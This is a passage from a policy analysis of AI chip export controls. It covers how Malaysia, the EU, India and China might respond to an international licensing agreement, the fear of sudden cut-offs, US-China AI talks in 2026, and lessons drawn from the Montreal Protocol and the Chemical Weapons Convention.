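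Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but not restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere that want to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. The November rule concerns chips entering Malaysia, so Anwar was apparently describing a separate demand in trade talks. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that five days later he called the chip restrictions quite worrying but under control for now, and that two ministers were to assess their impact.

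These governments would probably join an agreement that gave them what they are already asking for. Malaysia wants the names of importers and clear rules, and a shared registry would provide both. It would find it much harder to accept a condition that forced it to choose between American and Chinese investors.

### What do the European Union and India want?

The European Union wants plenty of chips and equal treatment for its members. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The $40 billion would buy about 1.3 million H100s at $31,000 each. The EU also plans several "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, so that European developers depend less on American cloud companies. This makes it a natural member of a licensing agreement,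 although national governments, not the European Commission, issue the export licenses.

India wants chips for a public program that rents computing power to startups and researchers at subsidized prices. The United States no longer limits India's purchases, so India has less reason to accept new conditions. If other governments had already decided who could train advanced models, India would probably stay out of a chip agreement, as it has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

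### The fear of a sudden cut-off

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

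The order concerned models, not chips. If Washington stops issuing licenses, a data center in Warsaw can keep using the H100s it already owns, though it cannot replace them. But a company that uses an American model over the internet can lose access within hours. The episode therefore gives governments a reason to buy their own chips instead of renting American services, and makes it harder to persuade them to give up training advanced models and rely on American ones.

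Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most countries cannot build everything they need for advanced AI themselves. The cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run them. They recommend that smaller powers negotiate guarantees of access, keep enough computing power at home to run models, and pool resources with their neighbors.

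A government that fears a cut-off can also keep copies of openly published models, many of the best of which are Chinese. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 35 chips would be just enough to hold it. Five standard servers could run a basic service, and that is far below any threshold BIS uses. Serving a whole country's businesses would take many more, but a government can prepare a modest reserve without asking anyone's permission.

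Under a chip agreement, buyers would be more willing to accept inspections if suppliers promised not to cut off access without giving them a reason, time to correct the problem and a hearing before someone other than the supplier. The United States offers none of this under its national controls. To make that promise, it would have to give up some freedom to act in an emergency, which American officials would be reluctant to do.

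### Could China supply itself, and on what terms would it join?

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has a TPP of about 12,800, so together they would equal about 485,000 H100s, or 210,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. The next chip on Huawei's published roadmap, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking thousands of them, which takes more electricity and uses more of China's limited supply of advanced silicon and memory.

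These were forecasts, but officials still described a wide gap in late 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips and had ordered few H200s while it built up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has an interest in saying that American controls work. He could still be right even though Beijing blocked H200 deliveries, because a government that wants its companies to buy Huawei's chips might refuse better ones.

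China objects to the controls on principle. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The commerce ministry had made much the same complaint in June, when it demanded an end to "discriminatory measures" after BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licenses (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)). China's objection to long-arm jurisdiction is less persuasive because it has claimed similar powers over foreign products that contain its rare earths.

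China favors international institutions that would spread AI technology, and it has not offered to let any of them license chips. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, which would help poorer countries gain access to AI. China might accept a licensing agreement that restored its own access to chips, but the United States and its allies would then have to give up the main purpose of their present controls.

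### What did Trump and Xi agree about AI?

The American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but the White House did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The term might cover the theft of a model, or only an attack on a power grid.

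Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected officials to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping them under human control (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met there on November 19, three days after BIS published its new rule. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

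Chips caused friction at the meeting, but there is no public sign that the leaders negotiated over them. Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on this. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the chip restrictions among the disputes that remained. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, the trade board that the two governments created this year appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which excludes advanced semiconductors and export controls.

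The next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. After that, Trump will face a Democratic-controlled Congress. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

An incident channel could still help a later chip agreement, because officials who report accidents to each other learn whom to call and how far to trust what they are told. But inspectors counting chips in Shenzhen or Virginia would need far more access than the channel provides. The White House has also ruled out going much further for now. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. On that view, the United States would refuse the international licensing body in the draft superintelligence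 treaty even if China accepted it.

Two broader international appeals in November set no rules for chips. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Negotiators on chips could borrow the idea of shared warnings but would have to write the rest of an agreement themselves.

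### How did earlier treaties attract members?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990, its members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members. They later also banned exports of the chemicals to non-members, and imports from non-members of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing both suppliers and customers. South Korea, which worried about its exports of cars and electronics, joined in 1992.

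Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 the richer members created a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for money and technology. Every country now belongs. Because the trade bans and the fund began at almost the same time, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but the order of events suggests that the bans alone would not have brought in China and India.

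The ozone treaty let non-members avoid its trade bans if they could prove they met its limits. A similar clause would suit chips particularly well because it would let Taiwan trade under an agreement that it could not sign. Taiwan has followed the ozone rules from outside, as it does nuclear safeguards.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, restricts trade with non-members according to how dangerous the chemical is. Members may not send the most dangerous group to non-members. Since 2000, the convention has also banned trade with non-members in a second group, which includes thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make both ink and mustard gas. For a third group, the buyer's government must certify the use. A chip agreement could similarly ban sales of the best chips to non-members and require certificates for weaker ones.

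The prospect of these restrictions helped persuade the United States to join. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. Companies normally resist inspections, but they lobbied for this treaty even though it would bring inspectors into their plants. Nvidia might also lobby for a chip agreement if membership opened markets that national controls now close.

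The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, but its trade restrictions did not bring in countries with strong military reasons to stay out. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and international investigators found that its forces used chemical weapons again afterward. A government that joins only to escape punishment may keep whatever forbidden material it can hide.

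Restricting chip sales to non-members would put strong pressure on Brazil or Malaysia, because neither can get large numbers of leading chips elsewhere. It would add little pressure on China, which the United States already denies the best chips. To attract China, members would have to offer it chips it can't buy now, and that offer loses value each year as Huawei's chips improve. If Chinese companies began exporting good AI chips in large numbers, Brazil and Malaysia could refuse the agreement's terms and buy from them instead.

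No country has withdrawn from either treaty, although both allow it. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would have lost trade and gained little, since its companies had already switched to other chemicals. A country that buys chips would also hesitate to leave a chip agreement, because it would soon need new ones. Supplier countries would find it easier to leave. The United States could return to its national controls the next day, because its foreign direct product rule would still be in force and Nvidia would still have customers waiting for chips.
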